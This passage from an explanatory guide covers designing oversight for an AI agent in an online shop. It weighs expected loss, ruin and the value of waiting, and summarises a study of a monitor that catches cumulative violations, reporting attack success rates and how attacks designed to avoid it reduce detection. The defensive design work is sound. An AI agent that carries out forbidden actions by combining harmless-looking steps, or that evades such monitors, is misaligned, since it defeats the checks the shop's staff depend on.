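For this reason, a team can't decide on each confirmation request separately. It should add requests in order of the action's expected loss, largest first, and stop when the next request would weaken the earlier checks enough to cause more loss than it prevents. Assigning newsletter approval to an employee who doesn't approve refunds would also help.

### Ruin, and the value of waiting

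The rule uses averages, which are a poor guide to losses that a business can't survive. Suppose each conversation has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a wrong call that deletes the customer database and every backup. Over 10,000 conversations, the chance of at least one such call is 63%. A person who catches 13.6% of these calls before they run lowers the chance of a deletion to 58%, and a check that catches 89% lowers it to 10%.

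The rule would recommend the check, which would save a lot of money on average, but a 10% chance of closing down is far too high for most shops. An insurer covering a thousand shops could plan around the average, but a single shop can't, because it either keeps its data or loses it. When a loss would be ruinous, the team should look at the chance that it ever happens. If no gate makes that chance small enough, the team should remove the agent's access or keep a backup that the agent can't delete.

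Averages also leave out the value of information that arrives later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build on a natural area, where building is irreversible but waiting leaves the option to build later. If people expect to learn more about the costs and benefits, building now gives up the chance to use what they learn. Arrow and Fisher showed that this counts against building even for someone who doesn't mind risk, so an expected benefit slightly above zero isn't enough to justify building.

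The same reasoning applies to the shop's newsletter. Suppose the agent has written one announcing a sale, and the supplier will confirm the prices tomorrow. The prices are 95% likely to be right, in which case sending the newsletter today earns 2,000 euros. If they are wrong, the shop has to honor them and loses 30,000 euros. Waiting a day costs 100 euros in sales.

- Sending now is worth 0.95 × 2,000 − 0.05 × 30,000 = 400 euros.
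- Waiting is worth 0.95 × 1,900 = 1,805 euros, because the shop won't send the newsletter if the prices turn out to be wrong.

If the shop checked only whether sending was better than never sending, it would send the newsletter now and give up 1,405 euros on average. Waiting is valuable here because the email is irreversible. If the shop could recall every copy for 100 euros before anyone relied on it, sending now would be worth 1,895 euros and there would be no reason to wait.

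Confirmation alone wouldn't help, because an employee who gets the request tonight doesn't have the supplier's prices either. A fixed 15-minute delay wouldn't help. The harness should hold the newsletter until the prices arrive and then ask for confirmation.

Sometimes waiting for confirmation has irreversible consequences. An agent that has noticed a fraudulent order shouldn't wait for approval while the parcel leaves the warehouse. A team can check such actions automatically and tell an employee afterwards.

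### When every step is allowed but the result is not

All these calculations treat actions separately, so they fail when the harm comes from a combination of actions. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the agent tries to send an auditor raw data instead of totals. A gate that checks only the last call would put the chance of error near zero.

The researchers call a violation local if the proposed call reveals it, as a payment to a prohibited recipient would. A violation is cumulative if someone can recognize it only by looking at earlier steps. To find the second kind, they built a monitor that works in four stages:

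1. A recorder logs each call that the agent makes, with its inputs and effects. It doesn't use the agent's own description of its work.
2. A tracker notes where each file came from. If the agent reads three sources and then writes a file, the file inherits the history of all three, even if the agent copied from only one.
3. Before an important action, the monitor works out the combined effect. Here, the raw invoice rows would reach the auditor.
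4. It compares this effect with the user's original restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". The last means that the record is incomplete.

A genuine summary also comes from the raw rows, so the monitor has to check both where the rows came from and what the agent did with them. The approval request shown to people takes its facts from the same record. An approval covers only the exact inputs the person reviewed, and the software checks again if those inputs change.

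The monitor served as an automatic gate in tests with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on tasks involving email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. Without the gate, the agents carried out a forbidden action in 110 of 240 runs with an attack. With the gate, which blocked both violations and unknowns, they did so in 13. The agents completed slightly fewer harmless runs with the gate, 206 of 240 compared with 214 without it. Each check typically took 24 milliseconds and needed no extra model calls.

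A second set of tests shows which parts of the monitor mattered, using 80 cumulative violations:

| Version of the monitor | Violations detected |
|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 |
| Without the links between files and their sources | 48 of 80 |
| Without the user's original restriction | 30 of 80 |
| Without the accumulated record of earlier steps | 16 of 80 |
| Complete, against attacks designed to avoid it | 60 of 80 |
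| Complete, but with gaps in the log | 51 of 80 |

The third row shows how generic rules can fail. A monitor that flagged sensitive-looking actions without knowing what this user had forbidden found fewer than half of the violations, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases.

People also found cumulative violations harder to catch. With the best request design, they approved 7 of 40 unsafe requests (17.5%) that could be recognized from the call alone, and 22 of 80 (27.5%) that depended on earlier steps. The monitor missed a smaller share of each kind, but on different test cases and with a complete log. Real tools often leave gaps in the log. With such gaps, blocking every call the monitor couldn't judge cut the share of harmless runs completed to 76.7%, low enough that a team might switch the gate off.

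Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a note of the missing evidence. The decision rule supports this. If one in five unknown cases is a real violation, instead of one action in 100, asking about a 200-euro loss saves 5.44 euros even with the low human catch rate. People would also get fewer requests, and the ones they got would need judgment.

The test cases came from scripted templates and the models were much weaker than current ones, so the detection rates may not carry over to a real shop. The shop can still use the basic method without building the whole monitor. If the harness labels order data by customer, a simple check can block an email to one customer that uses data from another customer's order. A running total of refunds catches an agent that pays out 2,000 euros in forty payments of 50.

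### The shop's six tools

With these numbers, most of the shop's tools need an automated check, and only actions that could cause large losses need a person's confirmation. The 1,950-euro threshold is close to the 2,000-euro daily refund allowance in the earlier example, so the shop can let the agent issue refunds until the allowance runs out and then ask an employee whether to renew it.

The bulk email needs confirmation because the possible loss is large and the requests are rare. If the shop sends four newsletters a month, an employee can spend five minutes reading each one, which costs 3.33 euros. If that reading caught half of the errors the automated check missed, it would save about 28 euros per newsletter. Nobody has measured how many it would catch, but catching about 6% of them would cover the cost.

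The only tool the shop should remove is the one that permanently deletes customer records. If ten customers a month ask the shop to erase their data and each request takes an employee five minutes, the tool saves about 33 euros a month. If the agent called it in a loop, it could delete all 50,000 records. The agent can pass the requests to an employee instead, and the shop normally has a month to answer them.

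When a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask the customer what they meant rather than ask an employee. For example, if someone who has just placed two orders requests a refund on "my last order," an employee can't tell which order they meant either.

| Tool | Assignment | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | Free use | The credential covers only the current customer's orders, and the harness labels the data with the customer's name |
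| `edit_address` | Automated check | The order belongs to this customer and hasn't shipped, and the software saves the old address first |
| `refund` | Automated check, then confirmation once the day's refunds reach 2,000 euros | The payment software enforces the 500-euro limit, the price of the order and a single refund per order |
| `email_customer` | Automated check | The recipient is the customer in the conversation, the text contains nobody else's data, and the number of emails per run is limited |
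| `email_all` | Automated check and confirmation | An employee sees the final text and the number of recipients, after any outstanding facts have arrived |
| `delete_customer` | Removal | The agent can forward a request for erasure, and an employee carries it out |
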